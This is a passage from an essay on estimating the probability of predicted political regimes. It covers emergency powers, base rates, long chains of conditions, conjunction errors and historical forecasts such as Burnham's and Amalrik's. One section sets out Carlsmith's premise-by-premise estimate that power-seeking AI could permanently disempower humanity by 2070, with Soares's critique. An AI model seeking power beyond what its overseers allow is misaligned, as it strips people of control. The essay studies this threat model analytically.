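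The cause of the emergency seems to matter more. Rydén and colleagues found that emergencies declared over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with weaker democratic institutions, those over terrorist attacks with no difference, and those over natural disasters with improvements on almost every measure. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, likewise finds decline after man-made domestic crises but not after natural disasters, and less abuse where the high court is independent and opposition parties can investigate the government. IGCC's *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test*, however, reports that repeated disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, mainly through emergency measures that prove hard to reverse. This finding applies particularly to states with little capacity to respond to public grievances, which may explain part of the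 disagreement.

Turkey is the clearest case of a government keeping emergency powers. After the failed coup of 2016, President Erdoğan's government ruled by emergency decree for two years, jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. It also held a referendum on a new presidential constitution during the emergency. The emergency ended in 2018, but the Israel Democracy Institute notes that the new constitution lets the president continue to govern by decree. In Hungary, successive governments under Viktor Orbán declared and renewed overlapping states of emergency from 2015, first over migration, then over Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine.

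During India's emergency in the 1970s, Indira Gandhi's government amended the constitution to limit judicial review of emergency declarations, but parliament later reversed the amendment. In South Korea, President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds, parliamentary staff and hesitant troops defeated the attempt within a night, and Yoon lost his office over it. His failure is better evidence about whether a president can seize such powers than about whether a president can keep them.

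The link is false if it says that governments "must" keep emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt count at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014, and if all those governments had kept their powers, most countries would be under emergency rule. "Will by default" is reasonable for parts of the state, such as agencies, budgets and legal precedents, though Higgs's evidence is mostly American. For a ruler's power to bypass courts and parliament, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that rulers are more likely to keep it after an emergency over war or unrest, and more likely still where judges and opposition parties are already weak. To estimate a probability, a forecaster would have to count how often governments gave such powers back. Lührmann and Rooney counted democratic declines instead.

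### How often regimes change, and how well models predict it

About 4 per cent of countries fall to a lower category of regime in any two-year period, for example from an electoral democracy to an autocracy that still holds elections. If that rate stayed constant and each period were independent of the last, about a third of countries would fall at least once in twenty years. A writer who predicts that a particular democracy will become an autocracy within two decades can start from that estimate and explain what makes this country different.

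The figure of 42 declining countries in 2023 includes declines that began years earlier, so it measures how many are under way rather than how many begin each year, and it can't serve as a base rate of this kind. Among declines that have begun, the count of 65 breakdowns and ten survivals leaves out 17 that were still unresolved. The share ending in breakdown will be 71 per cent if all 17 democracies survive and 89 per cent if none does. A forecaster should also check whose definition a rate uses, because the main indices agree closely on which countries are democracies but very little on when a country's regime changed.

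Statistical models are meant to improve on the base rate by identifying which countries are most at risk. The best known comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA. In 2010 its members published a model, fitted to data from 1955 to 2003, that distinguished countries heading for civil war or democratic collapse from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80 per cent accuracy. Of its few variables, regime type mattered most, and partial democracies with bitter factional politics were at greatest risk. Forecasters working with V-Dem's data later combined several models to predict falls to a lower regime category over two years, and these also had good accuracy in tests.

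Accuracy can be misleading when an event is rare. If countries fall in 4 per cent of two-year periods, a model that always predicts "no change" will be right 96 per cent of the time but miss every fall. Suppose instead that a model correctly identifies 80 per cent of the countries that will fall and 80 per cent of those that won't. In 1,000 two-year periods, it would identify 32 of the 40 falls but raise 192 false alarms, so only one warning in seven would be correct. That is still more than three times the base rate, which is useful to an embassy deciding where to send staff, but it is too low to justify making the collapse of democracy the next step in a chain.

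Two years is also a short horizon for a chain that reaches 2060. The models rely on a country's current conditions, such as its institutions and factions, and anyone building the chain has to predict those conditions first.

### Assumption-based planning

When a link has only moderate support, a writer can drop it, defend it, or keep it and monitor it. Assumption-based planning is a method for keeping and monitoring such links. RAND developed it for the US Army, which had been planning up to thirty years ahead by extending current trends into a most likely future world. Then the Soviet bloc collapsed. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), Dewar, Builder and colleagues argue that trends lose their predictive power in such times, and that planners should start from what they can know, which is the assumptions in their existing plans.

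The method has five steps. Suppose the opposition in the term-limit country plans to win the next election, while the president is ruling by decree after a bombing.

1. List the assumptions. The plan takes for granted that the decree powers will lapse before the campaign, that newspapers will print the opposition's statements, that the party can afford posters, and a good deal else that nobody has said aloud.
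2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period could break it. The lapse of the decree powers is both, because parliament could renew them and the president could then ban rallies.
3. Attach signposts, events that clearly show an assumption weakening. A second renewal would be one, and so would a decree on some matter unconnected with the bombing.
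4. Prepare shaping actions, which try to keep the assumption true. The opposition could press for a fixed expiry date, or go to court while the judges are still independent.
5. Prepare hedging actions, which help if the assumption fails anyway. To find them, planners imagine a world in which it has already failed. Here the party might agree on a joint candidate with its rivals and learn to campaign without newspapers.

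Choosing signposts takes some knowledge of how regimes change. *How Autocratization Unfolds*, a study of 63 declines between 1900 and 2022, finds that checks by courts and parliaments usually weaken first, then those by the media and civil society, and elections last. An opposition that waited for a rigged election would therefore get its warning very late. Signposts can also mislead, sometimes because an opponent intends them to. In Turkey, the president had secured similar powers in the constitution before the state of emergency ended, so its end was less reassuring than it looked.

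A forecaster can use the first three steps by treating the predicted regime as the plan. A link is then load-bearing if the regime would not come about without it. A court ruling could also lift the term limit, so the two-thirds majority matters less than it seems to in the story, and the president's control of the court matters more.

As Dewar makes clear, there is little evidence that the method works, because the surprises a plan avoided are hard to count. In late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar says that a typical application turns up one or two hidden assumptions of this kind. The method also gives no probabilities, so the opposition can use it to identify which assumptions to watch,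 but not to estimate how likely they are to all hold.

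## How probable is the regime at the end of a long chain?

The probability of a whole chain follows from the probabilities of its links. If the links are A1 to An, the chain rule gives the probability that all of them hold:

P(A1 and … and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × … × P(An given A1 and … and An−1)

Suppose that one-person rule in the term-limit country is five links away: the party wins two-thirds of the seats, it removes the limit, the constitutional court lets the amendment stand, the president wins a third term, and the president fills the courts with loyalists. Suppose also that each link has a probability of 0.8, given the links before it. Out of 1,000 countries in this position, the party would win its two-thirds majority in 800 and remove the limit in 640. The court would let the amendment stand in 512, the president would win a third term in about 410, and about 328 would end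 up under one-person rule. The whole chain therefore has a probability of about 0.33, even though each link is likely.

If each link in a ten-link chain has a probability of 0.9 given the links before it, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.35. For the chain to be more likely than not, its links must average more than 0.93. Few forecasters could defend that figure for a court ruling ten years away.

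Small errors in the probability assigned to each link also compound. A chain of five links has a probability of 0.17 if each link is given 0.7, and 0.59 if each is given 0.9. A forecaster who can't tell whether the links are nearer 0.7 or 0.9 can't say whether the regime is unlikely or more likely than not.

It is easy to overlook the word "given" in the rule, which means that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. If the amendment is the only way past the limit, the probability of a third term as seen today is about 41 per cent, because the election, the vote and the court case all still lie ahead. The chain needs the probability of a third term assuming all three have gone in the amendment's favour, which is 80 per cent. Multiplying by 0.41 instead would count the uncertainty of those three steps twice.

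### Links with a common cause

Links often hold or fail together because they depend on the same thing. Suppose every link has a probability of 0.95 in countries where officials are afraid of the president, and 0.65 in countries where they aren't. If the commentator thinks the two kinds of country are equally likely, each link averages 0.8, as before. But the whole chain has a probability of 0.77 in the first kind and 0.12 in the second, which averages 0.44 rather than 0.33.

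The chain rule still holds here, but using 0.8 for every link would be wrong, because each link that holds is evidence that officials are afraid. The correct probabilities rise along the chain, from 0.80 to 0.83, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, and their product is 0.44. After four links have held, the probability that officials are afraid has risen from 50 to 82 per cent.

Dependence can also lower the chain's probability. A party with a huge majority has less to fear from the opposition, so its factions may feel freer to fight each other over the amendment. If we know only that each of five links has an overall probability of 0.8, the chain's probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.8. A list of separate probabilities therefore leaves out much of what determines the answer. Finding out whether officials are afraid may be more useful than refining the estimate for any one link.

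### Several routes, and broad or narrow regimes

A regime's probability is the sum of the probabilities of every route that leads to it. Suppose the president has a 20 per cent chance of escaping the term limit by amendment, a 10 per cent chance of escaping it by a court ruling instead, and a 5 per cent chance of ignoring the constitution. Each route is unlikely, but together they give 35 per cent. Wendt's argument for a world state relies on the same effect, with a great many routes.

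The probabilities add up like this only if no two routes can both happen. Otherwise the forecaster must subtract the overlap to avoid counting some futures twice. Guesses for a long list of routes can easily add up to more than 100 per cent, a problem the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in experiments on experts.

Routes may also share a link. If all three figures are conditional on the army standing aside, and there is an 80 per cent chance that it will, the total falls from 35 to 28 per cent. The army then matters more to the forecast than the amendment does, because every route fails if the army refuses to stand aside.

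The regime's probability also depends on how much the writer specifies about it, because each added detail either lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. Suppose there is a further 7 per cent chance that a general or a successor ends up with the powers the president wanted. One-person rule then has a probability of 35 per cent, against 28 per cent for rule by this president. If this president gained those powers and then had a 60 per cent chance of ruling mainly through the judges, rather than through the party or the army, that more detailed regime would have a probability of only 17 per cent.

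A broad definition of a regime makes a forecast more likely to be correct but less informative. Almost anyone can predict, for example, that the country will have some government in twenty years. A newspaper editor deciding whether to emigrate may only need to know how likely one-person rule is, while a judge would want to know what would happen to the courts.

### Why detailed stories seem more likely than they are

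People often judge a story by how well its parts fit together, so extra detail can make it more convincing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call the resulting error the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. This judgment is always wrong, because whenever both events happen, each one happens.

They tested forecasters at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would completely suspend relations that year. Both groups chose from a nine-point scale running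 from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, over three times as high even though the second prediction required an additional event.

Students made the same error about natural disasters. On average, they estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2 per cent, and the probability of a flood on that scale caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1 per cent.

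Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group of forecasters saw only one version, so those judging the suspension alone had no reason to read it as "suspension without an invasion". The experiment does not show which estimate was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have been too impressed by a good story, or the others may have overlooked a serious route to a break in relations. If they had, the scenario was a useful reminder, but its probability still could not exceed that of a suspension from any cause.

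Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people finding it natural to ask how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. An invasion of Poland would make a suspension of relations much more likely, and this high conditional probability raises people's estimate that both will happen. In another of their experiments, 58 per cent of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had suffered a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had suffered a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29 per cent when the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, so the causal connection accounted for much of the effect.

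A chain that supplies a cause for every step can make a regime seem more probable than it is. "The president rules for life" sounds like a bare assertion. "After a bombing, the president takes emergency powers, replaces the judges and rules for life" sounds like an explanation, but it is less probable. Tversky and Kahneman still see uses for scenarios, such as stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. But they object to relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probability, partly because a plan that could fail in many individually unlikely ways looks safer than it is.

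The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that errors of this kind can disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Imagining 1,000 countries, as in the first example, is one way to think in frequencies. Asking for percentages isn't enough. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a survey had suffered heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had suffered one, 65 per cent still gave the second group the higher figure.

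### Silver's six stages

Breaking an outcome into steps can also make it look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each stage, and multiplying these chances gives at most a little under 2 per cent.

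Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports his later explanation that the early figures were "subjective odds" expressed as percentages, not the output of a statistical model. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, so Silver had too few past contests to build a model. A forecaster predicting an unprecedented regime has even fewer cases to work with.

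In the same review, Silver suggested that his starting estimate should have been 10 to 12 per cent. The poll analyst Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, doubts that anyone would have heard about this revision if Trump had lost. Wang also thinks that such a figure looks rigorous but isn't, and that the polls had long pointed clearly to Trump.

A single surprise is weak evidence against a 2 per cent forecast, since events that unlikely sometimes happen. The later stages are a better test. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the last two. Prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied a 75 per cent chance.

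Even this comparison is imperfect, because the market's 75 per cent reflected how Trump had passed the first four stages, including his lead in delegates, while Silver's 25 per cent also applied to cases in which he passed them only narrowly. Replacing 25 with 75 per cent, while leaving the first four stages at 50 per cent each, raises the original forecast only from 2 to 5 per cent. To reach the 10 to 12 per cent that Silver later preferred, the first four stages would also have to average about 62 per cent.

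### Is it a fallacy to multiply stages?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, used Silver's forecast to illustrate what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Arbital objects that this method can make almost any proposition look improbable, including ones that turn out to be true. Yudkowsky calls it "a doomed methodology" and advises against using it at all.

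The chain rule is a theorem, so an election result can't refute it. But a forecast that uses it can still have the wrong stages or the wrong probabilities. Silver's list of stages included a contested convention, which Trump avoided by collecting enough delegates. If a candidate can skip a stage, the probability of getting past it has to include the cases in which the candidate never faces it.

It is harder to imagine what earlier successes would reveal about a candidate. Suppose that half of all early leaders have lasting support and a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, while the other half are a passing fad and have a 10 per cent chance. Seen from the start, the average probability of passing each stage is still 50 per cent. But the chance of passing all six is 27 per cent rather than 2 per cent, and a candidate who has passed four has an 81 per cent chance of passing the remaining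 two. These numbers are invented, and Silver may have had good reasons to think that far fewer than half of such candidates had lasting support. Still, a probability of 50 per cent at every stage is compatible with very different forecasts, depending on how the stages are connected.

A third problem is that people avoid probabilities near zero or one. If a forecaster gives 0.8 to every link that seems likely, a story told in five such links has a probability of 0.33, but the same story told in ten has a probability of 0.11. Forecasters can check for this by splitting one link in two and estimating both halves. If 0.8 was right for the original link, two equally likely halves should each get about 0.89, so a forecaster who gives each half 0.8 has to revise at least one of the three estimates.

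*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) defends the method against Yudkowsky, who had called Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work an "egregious" example of the fallacy. (Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later.) Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities. For example, his figure for the failure of the cryonics organisation covered only cases in which society had survived. He admitted that it is very hard to imagine several surprising things having happened and to update one's views fully. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" failures that these alone added up to 75 per cent.

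Kaufman's best example of success is how businesses estimate how many people will complete a series of steps. He says that estimating each step works much better than guessing the final rate. An online shop can count how many of its thousands of visitors look at a product, put it in the basket and pay, then correct any estimate it got wrong. Nobody can repeat the term-limit country's history a thousand times, so the example supports the arithmetic more than it supports guesses about politics.

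Yudkowsky's objections therefore justify distrust of careless chains, especially long ones about unfamiliar conditions, but they don't justify giving up the method. Someone who estimates the probability of the final regime directly still makes assumptions about the steps and can make the same error as the Istanbul forecasters. It is safer to estimate it both directly and through the chain, and to investigate any large difference.

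### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) applies the method to a possible future in which humans no longer hold final authority. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that, by 2070, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential). His numbers date from April 2021, so they are more useful as an example of the method than as a current estimate.

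His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make plans to reach objectives and understand how power over people would help them do so. "Advanced planners" in the table refers to these systems. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Carlsmith's reasoning |
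|---|---|---|---|
| Building advanced planners becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, drawing on colleagues' research and expert opinion |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Planning and awareness help with many tasks, though collections of specialised systems might be enough |
| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Developers don't directly control a system's objectives, but tests may expose many problems |
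| Some deployed systems seek power and do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Less responsible developers will take the risk, though smaller failures should give warning |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | The situation would be dire, but people might still bring it under control |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Very likely, though he had not thought about it much |

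Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. He considered it a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Carlsmith also tested how far the result depended on his guesses. With low and high estimates for the premises, it ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. To see whether the number of premises mattered, he rewrote the argument with three, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent. This gives 4.6 per cent, close to the 5.1 per cent from the original six. The shorter version should be at least as probable as the longer one, because it drops a condition. The gap is too small to matter in estimates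 this rough, but it shows how easily even a careful forecaster can break the conjunction rule. The agreement between the versions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to make the versions consistent.

The way an argument is divided into premises is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a different list of claims, which separately includes whether an AI system knows it is in training. Adding a premise should leave the total probability unchanged only if the existing premises already took account of it.

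In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, but he did not publish new figures for the premises alongside it. The estimate can double without a dramatic change to any premise. For example, raising the third premise from 40 to 60 per cent and the fifth from 40 to 55 would bring the total to almost 11 per cent.

Some reviewers thought Carlsmith was still far too optimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI researcher Nate Soares called Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate "much too low". He gave 85 per cent to the first premise, 95 per cent to one like the third, and 95 per cent to catastrophe if both held, which comes to about 77 per cent. Soares expected governments and developers to respond badly even to clear warnings, so he saw little chance that people would correct the problem in time. Carlsmith thought smaller failures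 might well lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Most of the difference between their totals therefore comes from disagreement about how institutions behave, which more careful multiplication wouldn't settle.

Soares also objected to treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen, since survival may need many things too. Suppose that, once advanced planners exist, people keep control only if developers learn to build safe ones, nobody releases an unsafe one first, and governments act on early warnings. If each has a 70 per cent chance, survival has a 34 per cent chance and catastrophe 66 per cent. A forecaster who prefers middling numbers can therefore make either outcome look unlikely by choosing which one to break into steps. Carlsmith restated his premises in positive terms, but he kept the same steps and reversed each probability, so the restatement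 could not test the objection.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that its 5 per cent estimate amounts to 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. In the same discussion, Carlsmith acknowledged questions about multiple-stage fallacies, but argued that not splitting a claim into stages can hide how many things it requires. He also had a more general doubt about his own story, because it felt to him like a very specific way for things to go, and he thought such specific visions of the future were usually wrong.

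However, the story's fifth premise is only that humans permanently lose power. It does not specify whether one AI system would rule or several would share control, or how they would govern. A prediction that a single system will rule the world through a network of robot factories describes only one of the futures that Carlsmith's estimate covers.

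## How have single predicted regimes compared with what happened?

Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, so nobody can check it yet. Four predictions from the twentieth century are old enough to check, and their published reasoning is detailed enough to show which assumptions held.

### Lasswell's garrison state

Lasswell expected soldiers to replace businessmen as the most powerful group in modern states. He never set out his reasons in order, but in sequence they run roughly like this:

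1. Bombing from the air puts civilians in as much danger as soldiers, so the whole nation becomes part of the war effort.
2. Businessmen fail to keep a modern economy running steadily. Lasswell cited an estimate that the United States lost $200 billion of potential income to idle people and machines between 1930 and 1937.
3. Officers learn the skills of managers and propagandists, and take over.
4. They replace elections with plebiscites, suppress rival parties and force everyone to work.
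5. They use war scares to make people accept a shortage of consumer goods, and start a war when the scares wear off.

Lasswell gave no dates for these developments. The first link held in the Second World War, and again once both superpowers had nuclear missiles. The second failed because Western governments did much to steady their economies after 1945 and businessmen kept their position. American officers learned to run enormous organisations but still took orders from elected civilians, so the last two links never took effect there. In Japan, officers dominated the government until defeat removed them in 1945. In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party kept control of the army. Soldiers later seized power in many poorer countries, but Lasswell had already excluded such cases because he thought military dictators outside the industrial centres merely borrowed pieces of modern technology.

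The United States is an awkward case for garrison-state theory because it spent more than forty years preparing for total war without becoming a garrison state. In *Why Didn't the United States Become a Garrison State?* (1992), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg attributed this to Americans' hostility to a strong state, an argument he developed in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000). Cold War presidents had to get money, soldiers and influence over industry from legislators, businesses and voters who distrusted central power. Military spending reached about 14 per cent of GDP during the Korean War, then fell, and never came near the level of the Second World War. Congress refused to make all young men train as soldiers, and the draft ended in 1973. Private firms took over most weapons production from government arsenals.

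Cox (2001), reviewing the book, notes that this makes the United States an exception to the historical rule that war builds states. Domin (2002) also mentions the country's favourable geography and relative freedom from military threat. With only one exception to study, it is hard to say how much of the outcome came from anti-statism and how much from the country's position between two oceans. Nuclear weapons also helped, because President Eisenhower could threaten retaliation instead of matching the Soviet army in size.

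According to the Claremont Review of Books, academics commonly hold that the United States did create a garrison state, and the historian Michael Hogan is a leading example, though even he thinks the outcome could have been much worse. Much of this dispute is about what "garrison state" means. A permanent arms industry changed what the American government did and whom it paid. But voters could still replace the people who held final authority, so the country did not become the regime that Lasswell described.

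Americans also predicted the same regime from opposite assumptions. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* reports that opponents of fighting in Europe and Asia often said it would inevitably turn the country into a garrison state. Supporters replied that staying out would have that effect, because a German-dominated Europe would force the country to arm permanently. The United States fought and kept its elections, so the opponents were wrong that a garrison state was inevitable. The supporters' prediction was never tested because the country did not stay out.

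Lasswell's prediction may also have helped prevent the outcome it described. Eisenhower warned against turning the country into a garrison state, and he held military spending down partly for that reason. But Friedberg stresses that Americans' suspicion of state power goes back to the country's founding, so Lasswell's article can't explain much of the outcome.

### Burnham's managerial society

The American political writer James Burnham published *The Managerial Revolution* in the same year as Lasswell's article. He argued that capitalism was disappearing and that socialism would not replace it, since Marxist parties had taken office in many countries without creating a society of equals. He predicted that power would pass to the managers who ran production, a group in which he included executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers. They would abolish private property, keep the benefits,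 and rule from three super-states centred on Germany, Japan and the United States. Burnham thought the change had begun with the First World War and would take about fifty years.

In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), George Orwell found Burnham's account of the recent past very plausible. He then worked out when Burnham had made his specific predictions and compared them with the war news.

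| Written | Prediction | The news at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Germany wins the war and stays the core of a united Europe | Germany had overrun western Europe | Germany surrendered in 1945 |
| About early 1941 | Germany attacks the Soviet Union only after beating Britain | The Nazi-Soviet pact was in force | Germany attacked in June 1941, with Britain undefeated |
| Late 1941 | The Soviet Union splits, and its western half joins German Europe | German troops were in the suburbs of Moscow | The Soviet army drove them back to Berlin |
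| Early 1944 | The Soviet Union helps Japan to avoid total defeat | The two countries had just signed a treaty | The Soviet Union declared war on Japan in August 1945 |
| Winter 1944–45 | The Soviet Union conquers all of Eurasia | Soviet armies were advancing fast in eastern Europe | Soviet control stopped in central Europe |

Orwell concluded that "at each point Burnham is predicting a continuation of the thing that is happening". He blamed this on worship of power, which makes whoever is winning look invincible and makes change seem faster than it is. The table supports the charge of extrapolation well, but the motive is harder to establish, because someone who did not admire Hitler could have made the same mistake in 1940 after seeing how much territory Germany had taken.

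Burnham also counted the Nazi regime's freedom from public opinion as a strength, overlooking how it could also weaken the regime. Orwell replied that a government nobody can contradict is more likely to make enormous mistakes, such as attacking the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting and America was preparing to fight.

Orwell said that these errors did not disprove the general theory. Its assumption that socialism would not replace capitalism held up fairly well, if socialism means the equal and democratic society that Marxists promised. Salaried executives do run most large companies. But private owners kept their property in the United States, western Europe and Japan, and those economies were growing quickly by the mid-1960s, when the change was supposed to be complete. Germany was divided and Japan depended on American protection, so two of the three predicted super-states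 never formed.

Orwell made the same wrong assumption, also calling capitalism "obviously doomed". He predicted that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish, and that its existing policies could only lead to atomic war. The regime perished without an atomic war. His prediction about its fate would have been difficult to prove wrong, because he gave no date and allowed for two outcomes.

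### Amalrik's war with China

In 1970, when most Western experts expected the Soviet Union to last, the Moscow historian and playwright Andrei Amalrik argued in *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* that the state was decaying from within. The bureaucracy wanted only to preserve itself, and no social group was able to reform the state. He predicted that a long guerrilla war with China would then bring it down. Moscow would have to move its main forces to the Far East, Germany would reunite, the countries of eastern Europe would break away, and the Soviet republics would follow.

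Reviewers gave slightly different dates for the war Amalrik predicted. Kirkus Reviews (1970) put it at 1975 or 1980, while Reeve's *New Notes from Underground* has full-scale fighting by 1980 and collapse by 1985. Amalrik chose the year in the title partly to recall Orwell's novel, according to *Notes on Andrei Amalrik*.

The war with China that Amalrik predicted never happened, and by May 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was in Beijing restoring relations. But the later links in Amalrik's chain mostly came true. Communist governments fell across eastern Europe in 1989, Germany reunited in 1990, and the Soviet Union broke up into its fifteen republics in 1991. Amalrik had expected Moscow to lose its empire because its army would be busy elsewhere, but the army was available and Gorbachev declined to use it to save the governments of eastern Europe. A broader assumption, that Moscow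 would stop holding its empire by force, would have been correct.

Amalrik probably predicted war with China because the conflict was in the news. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought along the border in 1969 with significant casualties, according to Majalla, and other prominent dissidents also feared a war. Orwell's complaint about Burnham therefore applies to Amalrik's prediction of war, but not to his prediction of collapse, which went against nearly everything visible at the time.

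*Notes on Andrei Amalrik* also retells a story from the dissident Natan Sharansky, whose KGB jailers mocked Amalrik's prediction in 1984, four years after his death. They were right that the Soviet Union had survived to the date he gave, but it collapsed seven years later.

### Collins's overstretched empire

The American sociologist Randall Collins reached a similar conclusion around 1980 from a general theory of how states gain and lose territory. He had built the theory by studying border changes over about 3,000 years. In this theory, large, rich states expand at the expense of small, poor ones. States on the edge of a region tend to grow because they have fewer enemies to guard against, while those in the middle tend to break up. Over time two big rivals remain, and they either fight until one is defeated or exhaust each other. A state can also expand so far from home that it can't afford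 to defend its territory, and defeats abroad then weaken its rulers' authority at home.

*Two forecasts by Randall Collins* (Tsirel, 2017) summarises Collins's argument that the Soviet Union would collapse within 30 to 50 years. Russia had grown for centuries from a position on the edge of Europe, but by 1980 it had lost that position. It faced hostile powers to the west and east that were together richer than it was, and its border was too long to protect. Americans at the time were more inclined to expect defeat in the Cold War than victory.

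The collapse took eleven years. The Soviet Union lost a costly war in Afghanistan, then its satellites and then its own republics, as one would expect from a theory of overextension. But the collapse came before the period Collins had predicted, so he was wrong about the date by at least nineteen years.

Scholars still dispute whether Collins was right about the cause of the Soviet collapse. Tsirel thinks geopolitics mattered but economics mattered more, because Marxist doctrine promised that socialism would outproduce capitalism, and everyone could see that it hadn't. Sanderson (1995), writing to a mailing list of sociologists, confirmed that Collins had made the prediction before the collapse but said it "may be a piece of luck". Trubitsyn (2018), in *Macrohistory*, criticizes Collins for doing too little direct research to support his main claims. The Soviet Union had an expensive army,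 a stagnant economy and restless republics in the 1980s, so its collapse alone can't show which of them was decisive.

In *Prediction in Macrosociology* (1995), Collins argued that a successful prediction requires a theory that states the conditions under which an outcome will occur, and evidence that those conditions hold. A lucky guess therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does extending a trend without knowing what drives it. This standard is sensible, but it is easier to meet in retrospect, when the forecaster knows which conditions to emphasise. In the same discussion as Sanderson, another contributor doubted how much of a prediction Collins's writings before 1990 contain.

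The economist Timur Kuran argued in the same journal issue that revolutions will keep surprising people, because citizens of a repressive state hide what they think. Both men could be right, since a theory like Collins's might identify a state that has become fragile, while the year of its fall depends on when enough people discover that their neighbours are also fed up.

Collins's second forecast was that capitalism will collapse once machines leave half or more of the workforce without jobs. He considered five ways of keeping people employed and found none adequate. Tsirel objects that he overlooked work that needs personal contact, such as medicine, which grew from 5 to 17.5 per cent of American GDP in fifty years. Collins based this forecast on a simplified Marxism rather than on the geopolitics he had used for the Soviet Union, so his success there gives little reason to believe it.

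### Right about the outcome, wrong about the steps

Amalrik predicted the right outcome but got an intermediate step wrong. Similarly, the political scientist J. David Singer says in *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War* that a scenario he wrote in 1986 had the Cold War ending in the correct year, but through a very different sequence of events. If Collins's critics are wrong, Collins had the right mechanism but the wrong date.

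These errors would mislead people who rely on the forecasts in different ways. Suppose a West German official in 1970 had used Amalrik's essay to judge when Germany might reunite. The official would have watched the Soviet-Chinese border, seen no war by 1985, and concluded that reunification was a long way off, four years before the Berlin Wall opened. An official who followed Collins would have watched the cost of the Soviet empire rise but felt no hurry to prepare.

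A right outcome reached by wrong steps is also weak evidence about the author's next forecast, because whatever produced the error is still part of the method. A sound mechanism with a wrong date is worth keeping, provided that the author gave a date. Otherwise anyone can defend a failed prediction by saying that it is late. Nothing in Lasswell's article rules out the garrison state still arriving, 85 years later.

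### Why remembered predictions are a biased sample

People remember Amalrik and Collins because the Soviet Union collapsed. If one writer a year from 1920 to 1989 had predicted its collapse within ten years, the last nine of the 70 would have been right, even if all 70 had copied the same sentence. Anyone who had heard only of those nine would think them very perceptive.

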